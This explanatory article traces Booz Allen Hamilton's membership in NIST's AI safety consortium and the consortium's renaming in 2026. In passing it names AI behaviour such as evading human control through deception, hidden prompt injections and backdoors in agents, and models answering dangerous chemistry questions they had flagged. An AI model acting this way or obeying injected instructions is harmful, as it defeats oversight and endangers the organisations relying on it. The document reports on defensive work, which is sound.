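# Booz Allen Hamilton's membership in the NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium

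## How NIST set up the consortium and what members agreed to, 2023 to early 2024

Booz Allen Hamilton, a US government contractor that sells technology and consulting services, was a founding member of the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, set up this group of outside organisations to develop ways of testing AI for safety. The firm appears on the first member list, dated 7 February 2024 (NIST, 2024). Booz Allen said it would support three working groups, on capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. It is not on the member list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026, after renaming the consortium.

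NIST develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. Companies follow its AI guidance by choice or because a customer or another agency asks them to. In January 2023, NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of practices for finding, measuring and managing the risks of an organisation's AI systems. NIST still lacked good ways to measure those risks, and it acknowledged later that year that applying the framework would require specific improvements in the ability to evaluate AI systems.

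### The executive order and NIST's new tasks

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order's first principle is that AI must be safe and secure, which Biden tied to "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". NIST specialises in standardising measurements, so much of the resulting work went to it. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days, or until late July 2024, to finish a list of tasks.

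One task was to write a companion to the Risk Management Framework for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, video and other synthetic content. NIST also had to extend its secure software development guidance to cover such models. It had to start an initiative on evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, focusing on those that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to establish guidelines that would let developers red-team their own models, and it had to help make testing environments available.

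The order defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The testers use an adversary's methods, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. They look for discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, and ways someone could misuse the system, as well as security holes.

The order does not define capability evaluation, but the task makes the meaning fairly clear. It is a test of what a model can do, including dangerous things. An evaluator might measure how often a model finds an exploitable flaw in a piece of software. A red team might try to get an exploit from a model whose developer has trained it to refuse such requests. The two overlap a good deal, and NIST at first planned to put them in a single working group.

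Much of this work concerned what the order calls dual-use foundation models. These models have at least tens of billions of parameters, are trained on broad data and are useful in many contexts. They also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. Capability evaluation is therefore important, since testing the safeguards alone would not show whether a model met the definition.

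NIST's guidance was voluntary, but Biden also told the Commerce Department to require developers of these models to report how the models performed in red-team tests based on that guidance. Until the department set its own technical threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or with more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. So whoever helped NIST write its red-teaming guidance would be helping to shape tests whose results some companies had to report to the government.

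Much of this was still open when NIST (2023) published a request for information on 21 December. NIST asked the public whether a red team should test a model, a whole system or a particular deployment, who should sit on the team, and whether small organisations could afford one. It also asked for rigorous ways to measure whether a model worsens chemical or nuclear risks or helps malicious hackers. Anyone could reply by 2 February 2024 without signing an agreement. The consortium was a separate channel for organisations willing to do joint work.

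### The institute and its call for members

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, saying it was acting at President Biden's direction. The announcement coincided with the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended. NIST would run the institute, which would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, particularly by evaluating the most advanced models.

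A day later NIST (2023) invited organisations to join a consortium that it called a core element of the institute. NIST had run consortia before, including ones on reference genomes, genome editing and rapid tests for microbes. At a workshop for prospective members on 17 November, its staff presented the AI consortium as another of these, a public-private partnership on problems that companies share before they start to compete. The slides, NIST's *A USAISI Workshop*, name research, implementation and the consortium as the institute's three pillars, and propose four working groups, on generative AI, synthetic content, evaluating AI capabilities, and society and technology. They list red-teaming as one item under evaluating capabilities, but by February 2024 it had its own working group.

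The formal call, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), appeared in the Federal Register on 2 November. An organisation that wanted to join first sent a letter of interest, through a web form, by email or on paper. Besides an address and a point of contact, the letter had to state:

- the role or roles the organisation would play in the consortium's efforts
- the specific expertise it would bring
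- the products, services, data or other technical capabilities it would use in consortium activities

NIST asked applicants to leave out proprietary information and warned that it would treat nothing in the letters as proprietary.

NIST's press release asked for letters by 2 December 2023, but the Federal Register notice published the same day as the release said NIST would accept them "on an ongoing basis". According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), NIST had received more than 600 letters by 15 January 2024 and then temporarily stopped accepting new ones.

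NIST committed to selecting organisations with complete letters on a first come, first served basis, and to telling each applicant whether it had selected or declined them. The notice contains no scoring system or merit ranking. A place on the first list is therefore weak evidence that NIST had compared a firm's abilities with others' and found them superior, although applicants did need relevant expertise or resources to offer, and the list has only about 220 names, far fewer than the number of letters.

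Organisations that NIST selected then had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research with a federal laboratory. NIST staff told the workshop that "everyone signs the same one", so Booz Allen took on the same basic terms as OpenAI, the New York Public Library and any other member that signed a CRADA. NIST kept the option of a separate agreement for organisations legally barred from signing CRADAs.

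The February list marks five organisations as provisional members, including the AI company Stability AI but not Booz Allen. Other founding members included the large contractors and consultancies Accenture, Deloitte, Northrop Grumman, Palantir and Science Applications International Corporation.

### What members gave and what they got

NIST expected members to contribute technical expertise in at least one of 17 areas, including red-teaming, AI safety, methods of testing and validation, psychometrics and economic analysis. Members could also bring models, data or products, support the consortium's infrastructure, or provide space for visiting researchers, workshops and conferences. The notice sets no minimum contribution, so a company could meet the description by sending a few specialists to a working group or by lending a model and the computers to test it on. Membership alone is therefore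 a poor guide to how much work an organisation did.

Members were to work together to produce guidelines, benchmarks, testing environments and methods, including guidance on how to identify potentially harmful capabilities and red-team successfully. NIST promised that the work would be "open and transparent".

Joining the consortium did not award Booz Allen a federal contract. The U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a*, which governs CRADAs in general, excludes procurement contracts from its definition of a CRADA. It allows a federal laboratory to provide staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, "but not funds to non-Federal parties". A member may provide funds to the laboratory. Booz Allen could still compete for ordinary federal contracts.

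NIST's 2023 notice did not endorse members or their products, and nothing in its selection process would have supported an endorsement. NIST declined to guarantee that it would use every submission, or that the products members proposed would be used in consortium activities, but this was not an explicit statement that it endorsed no one. Such a statement appears in the wording that members may use under the amended agreement of 2026, which NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* reproduces: NIST "does not endorse any product or service used".

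Members were to help develop guidance and encourage industry standards. The notice gives them no authority to make rules, inspect anyone or approve a model for release. Where red-teaming results had to be reported to the government, the Commerce Department imposed that requirement under the executive order.

The main benefit of membership for a company was influence. A member could argue for its preferred methods while NIST was still choosing among them, and it would learn early where the guidance was heading. Membership also brought legal protections. The CRADA statute bars the government from disclosing trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtains from a partner, which is much more protection than the letters of interest offered. It also allows a partner to keep title to inventions made solely by its own employees, normally in exchange for giving the government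 a free licence to use them. These are the general rules for CRADAs, and NIST referred members to the consortium agreement for the details on intellectual property.

### Booz Allen's business and its earlier advice to NIST

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in influencing federal AI guidance, because federal agencies are its main customers. In its annual report to investors, *Form 10-K* (2026), the firm calls itself the federal government's largest AI provider, with about 400 active AI projects. It also runs a large cybersecurity business. Its customers include every branch of the US military, the National Security Agency and many civil agencies, and the Department of Veterans Affairs alone accounts for 10% of revenue. Booz Allen (2026) reported about 31,500 employees and revenue of $11.2 billion for the year to 31 March 2026. These figures come from two years after the consortium was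 founded, but the firm was in the same line of business in 2024. If agencies require suppliers to follow NIST's guidance, Booz Allen has to comply, and it can also charge other organisations for help in complying. However, Biden's order excluded AI used as a component of national security systems from the red-teaming guidelines, and some of the firm's defence and intelligence work probably falls in that category.

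Booz Allen had been giving NIST advice for years before the consortium was set up. In 2019 NIST asked for comments on a draft plan for federal involvement in AI standards. Booz Allen's reply, *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019), makes eight comments, and their main theme is auditability. The firm wanted standards that would require developers to build auditability into AI systems from the start instead of relying on separate auditing tools afterwards. It said an audit trail should include, at a minimum, the source of the original model, the technique used to train it, its accuracy, the date of its last tuning and the source of its training data. Ideally, it said, an auditor could look all this up at the moment the system produced an output.

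The firm wrote that private companies might have little incentive to make their models easy to audit, given how closely they guard their data and models, so it looked to NIST to drive progress. It also asked for common governance controls across agencies, arguing that separate teams were building one-off models with little coordination or oversight.

Another 2019 comment was closer to the work Booz Allen later chose in the consortium. In it, the firm complained that the draft plan neglected AI security. An attacker who corrupts the training data or the model can make a system give false answers, and an audit trail does not prevent that. Booz Allen asked NIST to engage industry in research on building defences into AI systems. It also argued that standards for recording where training data come from would help against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in the data a model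 learns from.

In April 2022 the firm responded to the first draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Booz Allen's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2022) was milder than the previous submission and answered yes to most of NIST's questions about whether the draft was adequate. It asked for two new subcategories, one on defining risk thresholds (the levels at which an organisation would treat a risk as too high) and one on frequently taking an inventory of an organisation's AI projects. The inventory was a sensible request, because AI development is often scattered across departments and managers cannot govern systems they do not know about.

 

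Booz Allen also asked for worked examples from fields such as health, aviation and agriculture, and for a clearer explanation of how classifying an AI system's task helps manage its risk. It reported that it had already added triggers and controls for AI projects to its own risk processes, and suggested that organisations with similar processes do the same. Booz Allen did not describe those controls in its submission or give results from using them, so the submission does not show how well they worked.

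## What Booz Allen promised in 2024 and what the record shows of the work

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium's creation on 8 February 2024. NIST said the consortium had more than 200 members and called it "the largest collection of test and evaluation teams established to date". Booz Allen was on the first member list, as were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers of advanced models. The list also included banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, more than 30 universities and colleges, and small research groups such as METR and Apollo Research that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

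Several of Booz Allen's rivals for federal work joined at the same time, and GovConWire, a news site for government contractors, named the firm with them in its report on the launch. Membership therefore did little to set Booz Allen apart from them, and the firm might have attracted more notice by staying out.

Membership cost $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*, which is negligible for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The staff time and expertise that members would give mattered more, particularly as the institute's funding was uncertain. A bipartisan group of senators had asked for $10 million for the institute in January, but at the launch it was unclear whether Congress would provide it. Rumman Chowdhury, who had formerly led AI efforts at Accenture, told VentureBeat that the executive order had created "an unfunded mandate".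 The outlook improved a little in March, when Kevin Stine, the director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, told a federal advisory board that the 2024 budget included an increase for AI to fund the institute. By then NIST had set up more than 200 formal collaborations for the consortium, according to the Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2024).

### Booz Allen's statement

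In a short published statement about joining the consortium, Booz Allen offered the government its expertise in national security, generative AI and adversarial machine learning. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can make a machine-learning system fail or reveal information, and how to defend against them.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's classification of such attacks, including the data poisoning that Booz Allen had raised with NIST in 2019. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the model's input but not the model itself, for example by putting stickers on a road sign so that a car's vision system misreads it. In a privacy attack, the attacker queries a model to recover information about its training data. The report covers generative models as well as older systems that classify or predict. HSToday's *NIST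 Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations* stresses that attackers can strike at every stage from training to deployment.

Booz Allen had a plausible claim to relevant expertise. In a press release, the firm said specialists in its adversarial AI practice, then led by Matt Keating, had worked with federal agencies on AI security for more than five years. Keating complained that agencies were rushing to deploy AI without working as hard to make their models robust. This was partly a sales pitch, but it shows that the firm had people whose daily work was close to what the consortium needed.

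The statement on the consortium is much less specific about what those people would do. Booz Allen wrote that it would "initially support" Working Groups 3, 4 and 5, on capability evaluations, AI red-teaming, and safety and security, "contributing research and insight for each topic area". It said it hoped to develop frameworks and guidance with other members. It did not name staff, commit a budget, offer a tool or promise a deliverable. Like NIST's own terms, the statement left the amount of work open.

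Other members were also vague about what they would do. Gary Hix, the chief technology officer of Hitachi Vantara Federal, spoke of "sharing our expertise and resources in AI". LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation that supports open-source AI, gave slightly more detail. White, Malaika and colleagues wrote for the foundation that people from its Generative AI Commons had joined all five working groups to contribute to the discussion and the planned deliverables, but they did not specify a deliverable of their own. Booz Allen's vagueness was normal for a launch announcement and is not a sign that the firm meant to do little.

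Booz Allen cited two earlier activities as evidence of its record. It had taken part in an AI governance forum at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that also joined the consortium. Its chief executive, Horacio Rozanski, had joined the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held in 2023 so that senators could hear from executives, researchers and advocates. Both activities show that the firm wanted a voice in AI policy, but they have little bearing on whether it would do technical work for NIST.

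### The groups it chose and the groups it left out

The two working groups missing from Booz Allen's statement were Risk Management for Generative AI and Synthetic Content. Synthetic Content dealt with labelling and detecting AI-generated media, and the firm had no obvious reason to join it. The omission of risk management is more surprising. Booz Allen had commented on NIST's draft AI Risk Management Framework in 2022 and ended its comments by saying it looked forward to giving more support on risk guidelines. The risk management group, Working Group 1, was helping NIST write the framework's companion for generative AI, a field in which the firm was offering expertise.

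Booz Allen did not explain why it chose these three groups, but the most likely reason is that they were closest to its security business. A firm that attacks and defends AI systems for federal agencies has more to contribute on red-teaming than on organisational risk processes. The word "initially" left room for it to join other groups later, though there is no public sign that it did.

NIST designed the working groups around the tasks it had been given in President Biden's executive order. *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024), a June slide presentation by NIST's chief AI adviser, described the groups as a way to "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of the order. The consortium had more than 280 members by then. Many of the tasks were due on 26 July, less than six months after the launch, so members had little time to influence the first versions.

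Working Group 3's relevant task was to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially harmful ones. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring method, which lets different evaluators compare models on the same terms. Evaluators also need guidance because results depend heavily on how they run the test. A model that fails a hacking problem on its first attempt may solve it with better tools or more tries, so two laboratories that test it differently can reach opposite conclusions. NIST's plans at its November 2023 workshop also included testing environments, which fit most naturally with this group. One example would be an isolated computer network where a model can attempt a cyberattack without harming anyone.

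Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, presented on the same day as Tabassi. She said the government planned to build its own capability to test the most advanced models directly, starting with threats to national security. The consortium's members would help work out methods, so membership would not have made Booz Allen an official tester of new models.

Working Group 4 had a clearer product, because NIST had to publish red-teaming guidelines by the July deadline. At the workshop, NIST had proposed that members develop "guidance, methods, skills and practices for successful red-teaming", along with ways of training models that protect private data. Booz Allen's adversarial expertise was most directly useful in this group. A company that does red-teaming for clients has to settle many of the same practical questions anyway, such as how much access to give the testers and how to record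 what they find.

Working Group 5's purpose is less clear. The closest item in NIST's workshop plans is adapting secure software practices to generative AI, especially dual-use foundation models. Those practices would include protecting training data and the finished model from tampering. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) gives examples of tasks the consortium's subgroups would assist with. The examples match the other four groups quite well, but none is for safety and security. NIST later described the group's subject as "model safety and security", so its work probably also included preventing misuse of models.

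NIST released the first public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on the July deadline. The draft gives guidelines for managing the risk that someone will use a model to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The evidence that it came from the groups Booz Allen had joined is weak. When NIST described its evaluation and red-teaming assignment, it credited support from its Generative AI Public Working Group, which it had started in June 2023, before the consortium existed.

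Bethany Abbate and Paul Lekas work on policy for the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group and founding member of the consortium. In their response to the draft, they urged the institute to use the consortium's expertise to "develop, red-team, and fine tune" it before finishing it, which also suggests that the members had not already worked through the text in detail.

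### The first plenary, December 2024

The members met in person for the first time on 7 December 2024, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* is the fullest official account of the consortium's first year. It puts membership at more than 290 and reports progress in all five subjects, but it describes only three pieces of work in any detail.

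The first was a voluntary reporting template that organisations could use to share data and analysis about how they manage the risks of generative AI. It accompanied NIST's generative AI profile, the companion to the Risk Management Framework. Its subject falls under Working Group 1, which Booz Allen had not said it would support.

Members also presented research on whether foundation models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Their findings covered assessing what a model can do, threat modelling (working out who might attempt an attack and which steps a model would help with) and designing the evaluations. These questions matter because a high score on a biology exam does not necessarily mean that a model would help someone make a weapon. The person might already be able to find the same information elsewhere, or might lack laboratory skills that the model cannot supply.

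This is capability evaluation, so it falls within the subject of Working Group 3, but it is a weak link to Booz Allen. The firm's statement does not mention chemistry or biology, although national security expertise could include them. The topic also seems to have had its own group. When NIST reorganised the consortium in 2026, it said it was "restarting" a Chemical and Biological Security Task Group from the earlier consortium. A firm could have taken part in the work on capability evaluations without belonging to that group.

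The third presentation covered safeguards against deliberate misuse, including misuse of models that companies deploy as a service. The developer runs such a model on its own computers and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. These measures do little if an attacker can disguise a harmful request well enough to pass the filter. Red-teaming tests for that weakness, and designing better protection falls under safety and security. This part of the programme most closely matched both the groups Booz Allen chose and the expertise it offered.

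These matches are by subject only. NIST did not say which working group produced each piece of work, credited the presentations only to "consortium members", and did not publish a list of the people or organisations that attended. The plenary is therefore good evidence that the consortium was active in Booz Allen's areas, but it does not show whether Booz Allen did any of the work.

### Looking for Booz Allen's contribution

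NIST's accounts of the consortium, the author lists of its main related reports and Booz Allen's own statement show no contribution by the firm to the consortium's work. The statement dates from the start of the project and describes only what Booz Allen intended to do. The firm does not appear to have since published an account of what it did.

Adversarial machine learning was the most specialised skill that Booz Allen offered, so NIST's work in that field is a natural place to look for its contribution. NIST does credit outside companies in this field. The title page of the 2023 edition of its taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, lists two of the four authors, Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson, as staff of Robust Intelligence, an AI security company. Robust Intelligence became a founding member of the consortium, but the work on that edition came before the launch, so it is not a consortium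 product. It still shows what a documented contribution looks like, with named people, a named employer and a public text. The 2025 edition, also by Vassilev and colleagues, includes Fordyce and Anderson among its six authors. Neither edition credits Booz Allen as an author.

NIST lists eight authors for the generative AI profile, including Tabassi and other NIST staff, and does not list Booz Allen there either. This is weaker evidence, since the profile belonged to a working group that the firm had not chosen. In its comments on the draft profile, SIIA (2024) said that as a consortium member it was "pleased to participate in the development of that product". This is SIIA's own account and doesn't specify what it contributed, but it connects the organisation to a particular document. Booz Allen made no comparable claim about a document from its three groups.

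Booz Allen may have contributed without appearing in the author lists, because an engineer who corrected a draft, suggested a test or explained in a meeting how attackers get past a filter would not normally be named as an author. But the firm's statement that it would support the relevant groups does not show that it contributed to the consortium's results. Even its attendance is unconfirmed, because NIST has not published rosters for the working groups.

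Booz Allen's other dealings with NIST do not show what, if anything, it did for the consortium. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the firm among those recommending particular security controls for AI agents, but the firm was responding to a public request for information. Its 2019 and 2022 comments were also responses to public requests. Booz Allen's involvement is easy to verify in each case because NIST collected the comments publicly.

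When NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that it had been "unclear what the organization has been doing" since it began. According to FedScoop, NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, which made its work difficult to track.

Taken literally, FedScoop's claim goes a little too far, because NIST had published the consortium's aims and the names of its working groups, and the plenary summary reports a meeting and describes some accomplishments. But the summary is a press release of about a page covering ten months of work by more than 290 organisations, and it does not link to any of the findings it mentions. FedScoop was right that outsiders cannot find out what each member did, which they would need to know to judge any one of them.

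NIST's formal call for members promised open and transparent work, but NIST told the 2023 workshop that the consortium would work that way "where possible", which left some room for secrecy. Some secrecy is reasonable. Companies will not discuss weaknesses in their products if competitors can read the minutes, and a detailed report on how to test a model for biological misuse could help someone planning it. Neither reason applies to a list of which organisations sat in which working group. The Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board, which advises NIST on security and also discusses sensitive subjects, publishes minutes that name who asked and answered each question. If the consortium published even a fraction of that detail, readers could tell whether Booz Allen had kept its promise.

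## The renamed consortium and Booz Allen's absence from its member list, 2025 to 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, six weeks after the consortium's first plenary. NIST had designed the five working groups around tasks in that order. The consortium survived because it was based on agreements its members had signed, and most of the order's deadlines had already passed. But its red-teaming work became somewhat less important, because Biden's instruction to make developers report red-team results ended with the order.

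It is hard to establish what changed for members in the next few months. In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their public partners. Those groups could include consortium members, but the report does not show that NIST rewrote their agreements then.

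### Dropping "safety" from both names

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The consortium of outside organisations officially kept "safety" in its name for almost another year.

The administration released America's AI Action Plan, a set of policy recommendations, in July 2025. According to FedScoop, the plan recommended that the consortium and private companies jointly develop a measurement science to support AI development. Measurement science here means finding ways to measure the properties of AI systems reliably enough for different laboratories to get comparable results.

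NIST announced the consortium's new name, the NIST AI Consortium, on 29 May 2026. It seems to have been using the name already, since a March copy of its consortium page has that heading. In the Federal Register notice, NIST (2026) cited three grounds for the change: the Action Plan, a 2020 law on AI research, and the executive order on removing barriers to American AI leadership, which Trump signed three days after revoking Biden's order.

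NIST said the consortium would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. One new aim is to promote the use of AI developed in the United States, which has more to do with trade policy than with testing models for danger.

### Six task groups instead of five working groups

NIST replaced the working groups with six task groups. The last column of the table lists the 2024 working group closest in subject to each, but the matches are approximate.

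| Task group, 2026 | What NIST wants from it | Nearest working group, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft | Early drafts of testing standards, which private standards bodies would then develop | Capability evaluations |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | Tools for a NIST programme that assesses the risks and impacts of AI | Risk management |
| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | A list of the main gaps and open questions in evaluation science | Capability evaluations |
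| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Remedies for misinformation, information leaks, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack | Red-teaming; safety and security |
| AI Documentation Cards | Standard templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests | Risk management |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Shared findings on measurement and evaluation in these two fields | Capability evaluations |

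None of the six is named for red-teaming. BENGAL comes closest, because it covers leaks and vulnerability to attack, which red teams look for. But its subject is narrower than the 2024 group's. NIST will run it with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, and its goal is to let analysts use language models with confidence. A red team working for BENGAL might test whether a hostile document could mislead an analyst's model, but would have less reason to test whether a member of the public could use the model to plan an attack.

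The skills NIST asks applicants to offer have changed in the same direction. The 2023 call listed 17 areas of expertise, including AI safety and red-teaming. NIST's application page, as updated in October 2026, lists 11 areas. It omits both of these but includes security vulnerabilities and testing methods.

The new groups' subjects would still suit Booz Allen, so a poor match is unlikely to explain its absence. In 2024 the firm offered expertise in national security, generative AI and adversarial machine learning, all of which BENGAL needs. Documentation cards are close to what the firm asked for in 2019, when it wanted developers to record where a model and its training data came from.

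### How old members stayed in

Existing members did not have to apply again. NIST wrote in its press release that they "must sign an amendment" to their cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), but in the Federal Register notice published the same day it said only that it might ask them to. By late July 2026 NIST had sent draft amendments to all original members "with active CRADAs". It expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which implies that they had slowed or stopped.

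NIST requires each member to name in its CRADA everyone who takes part, even informally or briefly, and newcomers must wait until both sides have signed an amendment naming them. If NIST applied this rule from the start, Booz Allen's agreement would show which staff, if any, the firm assigned, but not what they contributed.

The amendment also tightly limits what members can say in public. It gives them a fixed statement explaining that they are collaborating with NIST in the consortium to establish a new measurement science for AI, that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product or service used, and where to find the Federal Register notices. NIST told members that "any further public statements should not be made" and that it would act if it learned of any. Members may repost NIST's own announcements but must send opinion articles to NIST for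 clearance.

Some restriction is reasonable because a company could easily present its membership as government approval of its products, but NIST could have prevented that by banning claims of endorsement. Members limited to the fixed statement cannot name their task group or describe their work. Booz Allen's 2024 statement, which named its working groups, would break the rule if a member issued it today.

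The rule makes a member's silence much harder for outsiders to interpret, because a member that says nothing about its work after signing the amendment may have done a great deal. But the rule is a poor explanation for Booz Allen's silence before 2026, because other members, such as the Software & Information Industry Association, were describing their participation in their own words at the time.

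NIST could make up for the restriction by publishing more itself, and it still promised "open and transparent" work on the consortium page from March 2026. According to the October application page, only members get the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes.

### "Super intelligence" and the institute's move towards the White House

The institute changed its name again in autumn 2026. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes an executive order that directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but the order uses the term for AI in general.

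NIST carried out the order quickly. By 30 September 2026, it had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence* (2017). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On the consortium's application page, NIST now seeks expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology" instead of the AI metrology it sought in its 2023 call. The consortium still appeared as the NIST AI Consortium on its member list of 20 October.

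CAISSI's independence was also in doubt by then. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

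In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, described a looser arrangement. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. CAISSI had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, and it had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared political appointees would alter or suppress its findings, while others thought closeness to the president might bring it more money. Both accounts depend on unnamed officials, and they differ on how formal the change was.

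The consortium's members have their agreements with NIST, so moving a few CAISSI officials would not in itself affect them. Scale AI, a consortium member that builds tests for AI models, has also had a separate CRADA with the institute since 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports the first product of that agreement, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful applications. Scale tested about 30 advanced models and found that they usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Unlike Booz Allen's part in the consortium, Scale's contribution to the institute is easy to identify, because Scale has published a benchmark and named a researcher who worked on it with CAISSI.

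### The member list of October 2026

Booz Allen is not on the member list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026. Accenture and Science Applications International Corporation, two competitors that were also founding members, are missing too. Other federal contractors are on the list, including Deloitte, PwC, General Dynamics Information Technology, Palantir, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government.

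The list has about 190 entries, although NIST says the consortium brought together more than 280 organisations. Some of the 190, such as Boeing, are newer members that were not on the first list. At least 90 or so organisations have therefore dropped off the list.

Of the 13 organisations under the letter B on NIST's February 2024 list, eight are missing in October 2026: Booz Allen, Bank of America, BP, Boston Scientific, BABL AI, Backpack Healthcare, Benefits Data Trust and Humane Intelligence. One letter is a small sample, but with this many names missing, it is hard to infer much from Booz Allen's absence. Most of the absences probably have a more general cause than a dispute between NIST and Booz Allen, which would explain only that firm's absence.

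An obvious possible explanation is that Booz Allen had not signed the required amendment. NIST had sent out the drafts by the end of July and updated the list less than three months later, so it may have kept only the members that had signed by then. Booz Allen might have refused the new terms, its lawyers might still have been reviewing them, or it might have overlooked the draft. NIST advised members that had not received one to check "all relevant inboxes", and a company can easily lose track of its contact person in two and a half years.

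Booz Allen's original agreement may also have lapsed before the amendments went out. NIST sent drafts only to members with active CRADAs, which suggests some agreements were no longer active. The firm may instead have chosen to withdraw. Membership was worth less to it in 2026 than in 2024, because developers no longer faced a federal requirement to report red-team results and members could no longer advertise their work. But membership cost little and still offered a say in new standards.

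Clerical error is a poor explanation for the absence of about 90 firms from the list, though it could account for one. The list does contain mistakes, such as "Price, Waterhouse, Cooper" for PwC's full name and duplicate entries for both the University at Albany and the University at Buffalo. But many entries look as if NIST copied them from contracts. Thomson Reuters, for example, appears under West Publishing Corporation, and Indiana University under its trustees.

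The evidence therefore suggests that Booz Allen had no current signed agreement when NIST updated the list. It doesn't show whether the company had left the amendment unsigned, let its agreement lapse or withdrawn, since its name would be missing in all three cases. The date of the removal would help narrow this down. The amendment could not be the reason if the name was gone before May 2026, but would be the most likely reason if the name was still listed in August. The two lists show only that NIST removed the name between February 2024 and 20 October 2026.

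Neither NIST nor Booz Allen appears to have explained the absence. The firm's page announcing that it would take part was still online in late July 2026, although NIST had by then replaced the working groups the page named. The page is only slight evidence against a deliberate break before that date, because companies often leave old announcements online, and it is not evidence that the firm was still a member.

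### Advice to CAISI on AI agents, March 2026

Booz Allen remained interested in NIST's work on AI security. In March 2026, two months before NIST announced the consortium's new name, the firm answered CAISI's public request for advice on securing AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model and software that gives it tools, so it can plan and act with little or no human supervision.

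CAISI asked about three kinds of risk. Outsiders can attack an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read (indirect prompt injection). Someone can build a hidden weakness, or backdoor, into the model. A model that nobody has tampered with can still cause harm by pursuing the wrong objective.

The request drew more than 80 substantive comments. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, list Booz Allen among the firms that recommended a combination of three controls: least privilege, isolation and runtime governance. An agent that processes a company's invoices shows how they work:

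- Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. It can read invoices and prepare payments, but it cannot approve them or open personnel files.
- Isolation, or sandboxing, means running the agent in a closed environment. If an attacker takes control of it, the attacker still cannot reach the rest of the company's network.
- Runtime governance means checking the agent's actions against rules while it works. Separate software might block any payment to a new bank account until an employee has approved it.

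All three limit the damage an agent can do after an attacker has fooled the model. This matters because defences inside the model are unreliable. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that some of the comments cited attacks that got past such defences more than 90% of the time.

Booz Allen's advice was sound but common. Wallsten and Oh Lam call this the most frequently recommended set of controls, and CAISI had already mentioned least privilege in its request as something organisations were using. If NIST adopts these controls in its guidance, that will not show that Booz Allen persuaded it.

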